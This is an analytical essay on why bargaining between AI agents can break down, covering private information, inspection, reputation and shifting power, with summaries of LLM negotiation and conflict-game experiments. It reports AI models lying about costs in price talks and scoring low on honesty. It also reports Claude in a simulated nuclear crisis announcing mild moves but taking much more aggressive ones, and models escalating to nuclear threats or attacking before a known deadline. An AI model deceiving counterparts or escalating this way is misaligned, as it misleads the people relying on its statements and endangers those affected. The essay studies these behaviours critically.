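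Under-reaction matters most when only one side does it. Suppose model E always asks for half and model T asks for exactly what the theory prescribes. If the fallbacks are zero, both ask for 50 and every pairing reaches a deal. If the fallbacks are 60 and 10, two copies of T ask for 75 and 25 and two copies of E ask for 50 each. Both pairs still reach a deal, although the stronger copy of E would have done better by walking away. But if T is the stronger side and E the weaker, they ask for 75 and 50 and fail to agree every time.

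A test with fallbacks of zero would not reveal this, because both models would get a perfect score. The same would be true of a test with unequal fallbacks in which each model bargained only with copies of itself, as Shah and colleagues' models did.

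## Does private information make breakdown more likely?

In most of the experiments so far, both players knew what each would get from an impasse. The sides in a standoff have to guess this, and Fearon argues that a wrong guess can start a war that both would rather have avoided. AI models that haggle without knowing each other's price limits still usually reach a deal, often in more than 95% of the cases where one is possible. But haggling gives them several chances to correct a bad guess, while in a standoff the first refusal may start the fighting.

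### How one guess can decide between peace and war

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. A would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won, so fighting is worth 40 to A on average. B's losses from fighting would be either 5 or 30, and only B knows which. Fighting is therefore worth 45 to B if its losses are low and 20 if they are high. A makes a single offer, and B fights if the offer is worth less to it than fighting.

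A can offer 45, which B will accept whatever its costs, and keep 55 for certain. Or A can offer 20. If B's costs are high, B accepts and A keeps 80. If they are low, B fights and A can expect only 40. Political scientists call this choice the risk-return trade-off. If h is the chance that B's costs are high, the low offer is better on average when:

80h + 40(1 − h) > 55, so h > 0.375, or 37.5%

| Chance that B's costs are high | A's best offer | Risk of war |
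|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 0% |
| 37% | 45 | 0% |
| 38% | 20 | 62% |
| 70% | 20 | 30% |
| 100% | 20 | 0% |

Between the second and third rows, A's belief changes by one percentage point and the risk of war rises from 0 to 62%. A takes this risk for a very small gain. When its belief is 38%, the low offer is worth 55.2 to A on average, only 0.2 more than the safe offer.

An impasse rate measured at one belief is therefore weak evidence about the rate at another. It may not even distinguish between models that would behave very differently in a standoff. Suppose two models both reason correctly, but one estimates that 35% of opponents have high costs and the other estimates 40%. The first never goes to war, and the second does so whenever B's costs are low. An experiment that gave both models the true percentage would find no difference between them.

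The jump is this sharp because B has only two possible cost levels. Suppose instead that B's costs could be anything from 5 to 30 with equal probability. An offer of x then succeeds with probability (x − 20)/25 and, if it succeeds, gives A 60 − x more than a fight would. A does best by offering 40, and the risk of war is 20%. If the range were only 5 to 20, A would do best by offering 45, and there would be no risk of war. Private information therefore creates a risk of war only when A is so uncertain about B's costs that it does better with an offer B might reject than with one B is sure to accept.

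The threshold also depends on A's own cost of fighting. In the two-level example, raising that cost from 10 to 20 would raise the threshold from 37.5% to 50%.

### Haggling without knowing the other side's limit

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2025 haggled over products listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Every model played every other model and a copy of itself, as buyer and as seller, in 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds. Neither side knew the other's price limit or whether a deal was possible. No deal was possible in a third of the negotiations. In the rest, average deal rates ranged from 86% to 98%, depending on the model and its role.

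As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost but closed 95.6% of the possible deals because it then lowered its price quickly. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer at its opening price would often have failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest deal rate when it was the buyer, even though it conceded faster than any other buyer, so conceding quickly did not guarantee a deal. Reaching a deal was not always a success either, since GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit in 11.5% of the cases where no deal could suit both sides.

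Training changed the impasse rate much more. Bergemann and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to imitate another model's negotiations, and its impasse rate as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 3% to 51%, though it got a larger share of the deals it made. They then trained it by trial and error, with a reward that favoured almost any deal over walking away. Its impasse rate fell to 1%, and its share fell back to about where it had started. The opponent and the products were the same throughout.

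The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both sides can hide their limits and a deal may or may not be possible, no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile deal gets made.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, avoided this difficulty by making a deal possible every time. Five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each bargained with copies of themselves over groceries for up to six rounds. Depending on the version, both agents knew both limits, only one did, or neither knew the other's. Deal rates ranged from 97.5% to 100% across the versions, so hiding the limits had no visible effect on impasse.

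But the design made agreement easy. A seller of rice, for example, had a limit between $1.20 and $2.10, and a buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew its range, so it could work out that any buyer and seller could accept $2.10. This price is like A's safe offer of 45, and the agents had six rounds to find it.

Better-informed agents gained less, contrary to the usual theory. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of the gain and sellers got 29%. The uninformed agents tended to open with extreme prices, and the informed agents moved towards those prices.

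*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests AI models on a bargaining problem for which theory gives an exact prediction. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In the main experiment, the seller's initial information always made the two equally likely. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each playing a copy of itself, agreed 98.9% of the time. Theory predicts 100% for perfectly rational players.

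But the models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational players. With the delay costs that Liang and Xu set, the models realised 66% of the possible gains instead of 96%. Most of this waste came from slow agreement. The three weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of their negotiations, while the three strongest never did.

### When knowing more helps and when it hurts

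Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found larger effects of information in *Who Should Know What?*, partly because they gave the agents less time. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, at low reasoning effort. Two copies of a model bargained over a price, using at most two, four or six messages in total. In one version the copies knew only that a deal was possible, and in another they knew both price limits.

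Private information made breakdown more likely for GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7, as Fearon's theory would suggest, although the samples are small. With four messages, GPT-5.1 failed in 9 of 30 bargains when the limits were private and in 2 of 30 when both sides knew them. With six messages, Grok 4.7 failed in 6 of 30 when the limits were private and in none when both sides knew them.

| Dispute | Players | Limit on talks | Deal rate when a deal was possible |
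|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist and Amazon products, limits private | Five models in all pairings | 10 rounds | 86–98% |
| Groceries, any version | Five models, each with a copy of itself | 6 rounds | 97.5–100% |
| Supply contract, demand private | Nine models, each with a copy of itself | 10 rounds | 98.9% |
| Single good, limits private | Two copies of GPT-5.1 | 4 messages | 70% |
| Single good, limits known | Two copies of GPT-5.1 | 4 messages | 93% |

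The two-message version closely resembles Fearon's model, since one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. In completed deals, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 97% of the gain when they knew the buyer's limit and 69% when they did not. Knowing the limit let them ask for nearly everything with little risk of refusal, just as A would offer exactly 20 to an opponent it knew to have high costs.

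The effect reversed when the agents had to commit at the same time. Erdogan and colleagues also ran an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. The auction matched the highest bidder with the seller asking the lowest price, the second-highest bidder with the seller asking the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the buyer had offered at least what the seller asked, so each pair was in effect playing a demand game.

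In one version of the auction, agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. In another they knew the exact figures, and sellers asked for more while most buyers offered less. Nine of the ten models did worse with exact figures. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 64% of the possible gains, down from 95%, and Grok 4.7 realised 62%, down from 97%. An agent that can see a large gain may try to take most of it, and if its counterpart does the same, they don't trade.

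The price bargains support advising two AI systems to share what they know, but the auctions support the opposite advice. Which is the better guide to a particular standoff depends on whether the systems can still change their demands after seeing each other's.

### Hidden strength is harder to handle than a hidden price

In a sale, the seller's cost matters to the buyer only because it affects what price the seller will accept. If they fail to agree, the buyer's payoff is the same whatever the seller's cost. In a standoff, one side's strength affects both what it will accept and what the other side gets from fighting.

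Suppose fighting costs each side 10, and B would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak:

| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| B's value of fighting | 60 | 30 |
| A's value of fighting | 20 | 50 |

A can offer 60 and keep 40 for certain, or offer 30 and keep 70 if B is weak. A strong B would refuse 30, leaving A with a fight worth 20 to it. The low offer is therefore better only if B is more than 40% likely to be weak.

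Now suppose A overlooks what a refusal implies and values the fight at the average over strong and weak opponents. It will then make the low offer once the chance that B is weak passes about 28%. When that chance is between 28% and 40%, A runs a 60% to 72% risk of war because of this error. A buyer making a single offer for a product cannot make the same error, because the seller's cost does not change what the buyer gets without a deal.

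People do overlook part of what an opponent's choices imply. Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, had 96 students play a crisis game. Player 1 could challenge Player 2 or do nothing. Player 2 could respond to a challenge by giving way or resisting, and Player 1 could answer resistance by fighting or backing down at a small cost. Each player had a private number, drawn at random from a distribution centred on zero, and a fight paid more to a player with a higher number. The students earned money for guessing their opponent's number after seeing its choice. In the version where backing down cost more, the averages were:

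| Opponent's choice | Opponent's actual number | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Did not challenge | −1.87 | −1.44 |
| Resisted | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Gave way | −1.88 | −1.36 |

The guesses moved in the right direction, but in three of the four cases they moved only about three-quarters as far as they should have. After an opponent gave way, a third of the guesses were still exactly zero, as if the students had learned nothing. The students did understand that a riskier challenge is a stronger signal. Player 2's average guess after a challenge was 0.58 when Player 1 lost 0.1 by backing down, and 0.77 when Player 1 lost 0.3.

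Player 1 underestimated opponents who resisted, which is the error that could lead A into a war. The error did no harm in this game, because Player 1's payoff from fighting depended only on its own number. Tingley and Wang note that the guesses fitted the theory best where they mattered for the player's next choice, so people might be more careful when a wrong guess could make them lose a fight.

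Liang and Xu's sellers also did little to find out which type of buyer they faced. In theory, a seller should open with terms that high-demand and low-demand buyers would answer differently. The models instead opened with about 60 units on average, halfway between the expected demand of the two types.

Standoffs involve a more basic uncertainty, because nobody can give a defence system the true odds that its rival is strong. Even the rival may lack accurate information about its own strength, or about how much loss its owners will tolerate before they tell it to stop. In contrast, the grocery haggling experiments gave agents the true range of possible limits, and Tingley and Wang explained to the students how the computer drew the numbers.

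### When a group decides whether to fight

A side's willingness to fight can also depend on how it makes decisions, which its opponent may not know. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) compared individuals with teams of five. A coin toss made Player 1 strong or weak, and only Player 1 saw the result. Player 1 then escalated or conceded. If Player 1 escalated, Player 2 fought or conceded. Player 1 would win a fight only if strong, so escalating when weak was a bluff.

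Some teams decided by majority vote. Others conceded only if all five members voted to concede, so a single vote was enough to escalate or fight. If each member independently votes to fight with probability 20%, the team fights 6% of the time under majority rule and 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) under the unanimity rule.

Team members partly adjusted to the rule. Members of weak teams that moved first voted less often to bluff when one vote was enough, and their teams bluffed significantly less in two of the four versions of the game. But under the same unanimity rule, teams that responded to an escalation fought more often in all four versions.

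The payoffs also affected the equilibrium risk of a fight, which ranged from 22% to 56% across the four versions, although the odds of facing a strong opponent were always even. Real behaviour did not follow the equilibrium closely. Kim and colleagues found that a model in which weak first movers and responders chose at random fitted the data better.

Several AI agents might share control of a defence system, or one agent might advise a committee of officials. An impasse rate measured between two single models does not include the effect of the rule that turns advice into a decision, and that rule mattered a great deal in Ali's voting games.

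### Could AI systems prove what they know?

An AI system's statements alone are a poor guide to its limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model score the honesty of agents that knew both sides' limits when their opponents did not. The scale ran from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Training a smaller model to make more profit as a seller lowered its honesty further. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, it closed fewer deals with itself, and the share of possible gains it realised fell by up to 14 percentage points.

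A false claim can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' bargains, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer would pay up to 26.6. The buyer offered 25. In its private notes, the seller calculated that it would earn 2.6 at that price, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller rejected that too, and both got nothing.

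Two AI systems could prevent every war in the example with hidden costs if they could prove their costs rather than just claim them. Clifton suggests letting copies of the systems inspect each other. A would then offer 45 to an opponent that proved its costs were low and 20 to any other, and either would accept.

B still has reasons to refuse inspection. If its losses from war would be high and A would otherwise make the safe offer, inspection lowers B's share from 45 to 20. If its losses would be low, B gets 45 from A's offer after an inspection and expects the same from fighting without one. A gets the whole benefit of avoiding the war, so B would rather fight if inspection reduced its payoff by even 1.

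A could solve this by promising 50 to any opponent that proves its costs are low. Both sides would then do better than in a war, since B would get 50 instead of 45 and A would get 50 instead of 40. But once B has opened itself to inspection, A has an incentive to go back to offering 45. Solving the information problem this way therefore creates a commitment problem, because the promise works only if something binds A to it.

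Inspection can also weaken B. Suppose A learns enough from B's code to raise its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. Fighting is then worth 35 to a low-cost B instead of 45, so A needs to offer only 35. This gives B a reason to refuse inspection, just as Japan had a reason in 1904 not to explain how it planned to beat Russia.

Sharing facts with a mediator instead of the opponent might avoid some of these problems. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents traded several goods. A third copy of the model received both sides' exact values and proposed a trade that would maximise their total gain, and each agent then accepted or rejected it privately. With four models, mediation achieved close to the largest possible gain. When the agents negotiated directly, they did better if they knew only how the other side ranked the goods than if they knew its exact values. However,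 the experimenters gave the mediator true figures, whereas a mediator in a standoff would have to check what each side reported.

Checking would be difficult even with full access to an AI system. The other side could read its instructions and run a copy in simulated crises, but a copy that backs down in a test may not do so in a real dispute. Merely changing the units altered how Han and colleagues' models behaved. Many relevant facts are also not in the code. Inspecting a logistics agent would not reveal how much cargo its owner has in storage, or whether the owner will give it new instructions tomorrow.

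## What do repetition, reputation and shifting power change?

In the inspection example, A promised 50 to an opponent that proved its costs were low, and then had an incentive to pay only 45. A would be less tempted to break its promise if it had to bargain with the same opponent again. A one-shot demand game leaves out this effect because nothing the players do affects a later encounter.

But expecting to deal with each other again can also make conflict more likely. Each side has more reason to build a reputation for stubbornness, and a side that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight while it is still strong. In one experiment, people fought about three times as often when the side that was growing stronger could go back on its offer.

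### How a future can keep the peace

Suppose two logistics agents have agreed to share a port's berths. On any day, either can gain an extra 20 by taking more than its share, but the other will then stop cooperating, which costs the cheat 10 on every later day. If there is always a probability d that they will meet again, they can expect d/(1 − d) further meetings. Cheating pays only if:

20 > 10 × d/(1 − d), so d < 2/3

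If d is 0.9, the agents can expect nine more meetings, so an agent that cheats gains 20 and loses 90. If d is 0.5, they can expect only one more, so it gains 20 and loses 10. Agents that meet every day may therefore keep a deal without a court to enforce it.

Repetition also gives players a chance to learn. Two players who both asked for 60 in the first round can avoid another clash by taking turns asking for 60 while the other asks for 40. But the threat of punishment can sustain many deals, including very unequal ones, so the players may still disagree about which to adopt.

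The threat of punishment is weaker if both sides know when they will meet for the last time. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so a player that cares only about its own payoff will cheat then. If both expect this, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round of Affonso's games, so not every AI model follows it.

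### Why it can pay to seem stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) shows how a small chance of meeting a stubborn opponent can cause long delays between rational players. Suppose each player has a 5% chance of being a stubborn type that always demands 70 out of 100 and never accepts less. Flexible players have a reason to copy this demand, just as many people copied the robots in Heggedal and colleagues' experiment when nobody could walk out.

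If both demand 70, each must decide whether to give in or wait for the other to do so. Suppose the prize shrinks by 10% per round. A player that gives in now gets 30. If it waits a round, it gets 63 if the other gives in, and otherwise it can still give in and get 27. It is willing to do either if the chance q that the other gives in satisfies:

63q + 27(1 − q) = 30, so q = 1/12, or about 8%

In equilibrium, each side gives in with roughly this probability per round. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn, and after about 34 rounds every flexible player has given in. A flexible player averages 30, which is no more than it would get by giving in at once and less than the 50 it would get from an even split.

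These talks fail permanently only if both players are truly stubborn, which happens 0.25% of the time. But if an experimenter stopped them without warning after five rounds, about 42% of pairs would not yet have agreed ((11/12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.42). The measured impasse rate would therefore depend mostly on how long the experimenter let the talks run.

In theory, a side that seems more likely to be stubborn has an advantage, because its opponent will sometimes give in immediately. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer tested the theory in a 2015 experiment in which some players faced computers that never moved from a fixed demand. People imitated the computers' demands, as the theory predicts.

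In Abreu and Gul's model, a reputation lasts for a single negotiation, but an AI system might keep one across thousands. If a developer licenses the same negotiating model to many retailers, a port that sees one copy reject a reasonable offer learns something about all of them. The refusal loses money in that negotiation but may get the other copies better terms. If two developers train their models to be stubborn for this reason, the models will clash whenever they meet. A laboratory that runs each game separately and tells nobody the results removes this motive.

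### Fighting before the balance shifts

Fearon's commitment problem is a more serious danger. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A fight now would settle both years and cost each side 20. A would win with probability 0.9 this year but only 0.1 next year. If A fights now, it can expect:

0.9 × 200 − 20 = 160

If A keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year, even if B gives up everything. Next year, B could expect 70 from a fight (0.9 × 100 − 20), so it would refuse any deal that gave it less, and A could get at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to A, so A fights.

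B's expected payoff from this fight is zero (0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0). Both sides would prefer to fighting a binding deal that gave A 180 over the two years and B 20. But A can get at most 100 this year, so B would have to give A the other 80 next year and keep only 20. B could get at least 70 by fighting next year instead, so A knows that B would break the deal.

Whether A has reason to fight depends on how far its chance of winning falls. If it fell only to 0.5, B could expect 30 from a fight next year, and peace would be worth up to 170 to A. A would then have no reason to fight as long as B gave up enough this year. If A's chance fell to 0.4, fighting and peace would be equally good for A.

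Quek (2013) tested a similar problem on 70 Harvard students for a doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War*. In each encounter, two players representing countries bargained over 10 points. They started with equal strength, and a war at that stage left each with 3 points. Country A made a demand, and Country B either accepted it or fought. If B accepted, A became stronger, and a war would then leave A with 5 points and B with 1. In half of the rounds, A had to keep its original demand. In the other half, A could change it after growing stronger.

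The players went to war in 20% of encounters when A's demand was binding and 59% when it was not. When the demand was not binding and B let A grow stronger, A went back on its offer 93% of the time. Many players in B's position evidently expected this, since 89% of the wars in this condition started before A grew stronger.

After five rounds, Quek switched the two conditions. The war rate rose from 22% to 67% in a single round among players who lost the binding demand, and fell from 63% to 25% among those who gained it. The gap widened with experience. In rounds eight to ten, the rates were 6% with a binding demand and 65% without one. In a later version where B could attack without waiting to hear A's demand, the rates were 8% with a binding demand and 73% without one.

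Quek also varied whether players knew each other's costs of war:

| | Costs known | Costs private |
|---|---|---|
| A's demand is binding | 17% | 23% |
| A can change its demand | 63% | 55% |

Overall, 40% of encounters ended in war when players knew the costs and 39% when they did not. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015), a journal article based on this research, concludes that private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

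That result is weak evidence about private information in general, because private information had little chance to affect the outcome in this experiment. Quek told players in the private condition that their opponent's cost could be anything from 0 to 4, but gave everyone a cost of 2. Given that uncertainty, A's best binding demand is 6 or 7 points, and either demand earns it 5.4 on average. An opponent whose cost is 2 gets only 3 from a war, so it does at least as well by accepting either demand. In Fearon's theory, private information leads to war when an opponent's costs turn out to be low, which never happened in this experiment.

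The effect of binding demands is far more convincing. Quek suggests that it could be larger in real crises, because people may be less trusting when a broken promise could get people killed instead of losing them money. But war also costs more in a real crisis. In the two-year example, A would prefer the best peaceful deal if a war cost each side more than 35, so higher stakes could also weaken the commitment problem.

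### When a longer future brings more conflict

Quek's players always faced two stages, whereas Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, varied how likely the players were to meet again. In each period, A proposed how to divide a dollar. If B refused, each paid 20 cents, and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that period and every later one. B had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 30% chance after that. For half of the 72 participants, the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each period. For the other half, it had a 30% chance.

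With a 70% chance of continuing, a pair could expect 3.33 periods, so refusing in the first was worth $2.13 to B (0.7 × 3.33 − 0.20). Accepting would weaken B, which could then expect only about 24 cents in each later period. Accepting was therefore worth only $1.56 even if B got the whole first dollar, so in theory B should always refuse. With a 30% chance of continuing, refusing was worth 80 cents, and B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

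| First offers that B refused | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first half of the experiment | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second half | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second half | 61% | 35% |

Players refused more often when the future was likely to be longer, but only once they had some experience. The difference was barely significant across all offers but much clearer for generous ones. Many of the refusals in the 30% group were probably responses to low offers, because A offered only 63 cents on average. The effect was in the predicted direction, but refusal rates were far from the theoretical 100% and 0%.

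Tingley also ran the game with students in a course on game theory, some before and some after a lecture on how repetition can encourage cooperation. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, although this difference could be due to chance.

A longer future had a larger effect in McBride and Skaperdas (2009), *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, where neither side expected to weaken. In the experiment, 72 UCLA students played in pairs. Each round, a pair could split 100 points evenly, but each player then had to spend 30 to protect their position, which left them with 20. Either player could instead force a coin toss. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later round, and no longer had to spend anything on protection. The loser lost 30 points and got nothing afterwards.

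| Chance of another round | Average value of splitting | Average value of the coin toss | Players who chose the toss | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The toss became attractive because the winner of one risky round could avoid paying for protection in all later rounds. When there were no later rounds, a minority of players chose the toss, but half the pairs still ended up with it because one player could impose it on the other.

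In the berth example, a longer future discourages cheating because the victim will still be there to retaliate, but in these two experiments the loser of a fight can never retaliate. Whether a longer future favours peace therefore depends largely on whether one side can remove the other for good.

### AI models that could attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini) a repeated choice between attacking and doing nothing. Each model played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320 games. The best outcome for an agent was to attack while the others did nothing. Peace was second best, everyone attacking was third, and doing nothing while another attacked was worst. A game ended at the first attack or after ten rounds, but the agents knew about the ten-round limit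 in only one version.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, end unknown | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, end unknown | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, end known | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents, end unknown, with messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. The agents often explained their attacks by backward induction, and most attacked before the last round. Waiting was riskier than in Affonso's games, where a betrayed player could respond in the next round.

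Knowing when the game would end also removed the differences between models. Across all four versions, GPT-5's games ended in war 96% of the time, Gemini's 85%, GPT-5 Mini's 75% and Sonnet's 32.5%. None of Sonnet's games ended in war in the basic version or the one with messages, and 30% did with three agents, but all of them did when it knew when the game would end. A buyer who chose Sonnet for its record in the basic game would therefore not have lowered the risk of war in a dispute with a known end.

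Some of the increase with three agents occurs because there is one more agent that might attack. But individual agents also attacked more often. In the three-agent version, 149 of 240 agents attacked (62%), compared with 79 of 160 (49%) in the basic version.

When agents could send messages, the number of wars that began in round one fell from 51 to 33, which accounts for the entire reduction in wars. Chupilkin credits the messages with helping agents signal their intentions and build trust, but an agent could read a message only in the round after it was sent, so neither agent had read anything when it made its first choice. The content of the messages could hardly have made a difference later, since only one war began after round one even without messages. The agents may have been more peaceful because they expected to be able to talk, or because the prompt mentioned a public channel.

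The 65% figure is also hard to interpret because Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them values. Whether it makes sense to attack depends on how the value of attacking alone compares with the value of several rounds of peace. If attacking alone is worth 10, an agent has good reason to wait when each peaceful round is worth 9, but much less reason when each is worth 1. Both cases fit the ranking, so two models could reason equally well and choose differently because they assumed different values.

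These rates are not impasse rates either, because the agents had nothing to divide and made no demands. The agents' relative strength never changed, so the experiment does not test how the models would handle the commitment problem in the two-year example. Chupilkin presents the game as a way to explore theories of conflict and does not claim that the results apply directly to states.

### How quickly could power shift between AI systems?

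The balance of power between states can take years to change as economies and populations grow. AI systems could gain or lose an advantage much faster. A developer can replace a model overnight. An owner can rent computers to run more copies of it, or suddenly give it control of more money or equipment. If a developer announces the release date of a stronger model, its rivals know how long they have to act.

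Software flaws could create an especially sharp shift in power. If one defence system discovers a way to disable its rival's radar but expects the rival to fix the flaw within a week, it is in A's position in the two-year example, with a large advantage that will soon disappear. The rival might promise not to exploit its restored strength, but nothing would enforce that promise. If the first system revealed the flaw in return for a concession, it would give up its advantage, since the rival could fix the flaw and then refuse to make the concession.

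A rapid shift in power is less dangerous if a fight settles only the present dispute. Suppose A and B could fight over this year's 100 without affecting next year's. A could expect 70 from fighting now, and next year it would be just as weak whether or not it had fought. A would therefore prefer any deal that gave it more than 70 this year to a fight, and B would accept such a deal because it could expect to lose 10 by fighting.

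Many disputes between commercial AI systems are probably like this. A logistics agent that loses today's berths can compete for tomorrow's, and its owner can restore damaged software from a backup. The commitment problem is more serious if the winner can seize territory, destroy equipment that takes years to replace or lock a rival out of a market. A one-shot demand game may therefore exaggerate the danger at the port, where the agents meet daily and can retaliate. It also leaves out the reason to strike first, so it may hide the danger between the defence systems.

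Better reasoning might not help. Suppose model R works out how each side will behave once power has shifted, while model N trusts promises. In a demand game, both ask for 50, so both always reach agreement. When each model plays A in the two-year example, N accepts B's promise and gets at most 130, while R fights every time.

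## Do AI models act alike in games, simulated crises and situations with real consequences?

As with models R and N, how real models compare can depend on the setting. Anthropic's Claude models ask for relatively little in demand games and attack less often than their rivals in simple conflict games. But in a simulated nuclear crisis, a Claude model escalated more than either of the models it faced. In several kinds of test, though, some models become much more aggressive when they know that an encounter is about to end.

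### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously, so neither could react to the other until the next turn.

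The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number for the analysis but showed the models only descriptions in words. These are some of the steps:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession |
| 0 | Return to the starting line |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts |
| 450 | Use of tactical nuclear weapons |
| 850 | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack |
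| 1,000 | All-out strategic nuclear war |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. A threat at 850 counts even if nobody launches anything, so a nuclear weapon wasn't necessarily used in all 20. Models reached 1,000 three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and a feature that Payne included to imitate accidents in war raised both to 1,000.

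The models made around 650 choices without a single concession. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, so a player choosing at random would have conceded about 27% of the time. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which happened 45 times. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

The rules explain part of this. The side that took the more aggressive action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Conceding therefore lost territory and brought nothing in return. The two sides also couldn't end a game by agreement. A game ended when one side gained a decisive amount of territory, one side surrendered, both were destroyed, or the turns ran out. Payne's games therefore have no impasse rate, and they can't show why two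 sides would fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war.

The prompts also set up a confrontation. They cast one side as the aggressor, gave one leader a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. Even so, escalation wasn't inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither copy went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

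### What a deadline did

GPT-5.2 was restrained only in games without a stated deadline. Nine of the games had no deadline and 12 had one. In a typical game, GPT-5.2's most extreme action was at level 175 without a deadline and at 900 with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Claude's typical maximum was about 850 either way. It won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one.

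In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the final turn. Gemini, its opponent, had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and predicted a conventional attack. Forecasting conflict from a past failure rate relies on the same reasoning, which failed here because the last turn was unlike the 18 before it.

Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so other features of those scenarios may account for some of the change. But much simpler games showed a change in the same direction. One Gemini model in Affonso's study stopped cooperating altogether in the final round, and all of Chupilkin's two-agent games ended in war when the agents knew how long the game would last.

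However, different models reacted most in the two experiments. In Chupilkin's simple game, Claude Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game when the end was known, whereas a deadline barely affected the Claude model in Payne's simulated crisis. A known end therefore seems dangerous in both kinds of setting, but a buyer could not have used the simple game to predict which model a deadline would affect in the crisis.

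### What Claude announced and what it did

Payne also compared each announcement with the action that followed. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini about half the time. Claude's average hides a large difference between mild and severe actions:

| Level of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
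|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

On turn 40 of one game, for example, Claude announced nuclear posturing at level 175 and then made a strategic nuclear threat at level 850. An observer who had seen only its mild actions would have thought its announcements were fairly reliable. Payne argues that Claude built up trust when little was at risk and exploited it later, and that its opponents failed to adapt even though they could see the record.

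Sorting the data by what Claude did exaggerates the pattern, though. Suppose a model tosses a coin to decide whether to announce a mild or a severe action, then tosses it again to decide which to take. None of its mild actions can be more aggressive than announced, but half of its severe ones will be, even though it has no strategy. But this model would match its announcements half the time at both levels, so coin tosses don't explain why Claude's matches fell from 84% to 27% and 40%. Claude probably did become less reliable as its actions became more severe. It is harder to tell from these counts whether it was reliable earlier in order to win trust.

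This is a problem for forecasters even with a single model in a single game. Someone who tested two defence systems on minor incidents and found that both did what they had announced would have learned little about whether they would do so in a serious one.

### Asking for advice instead of action

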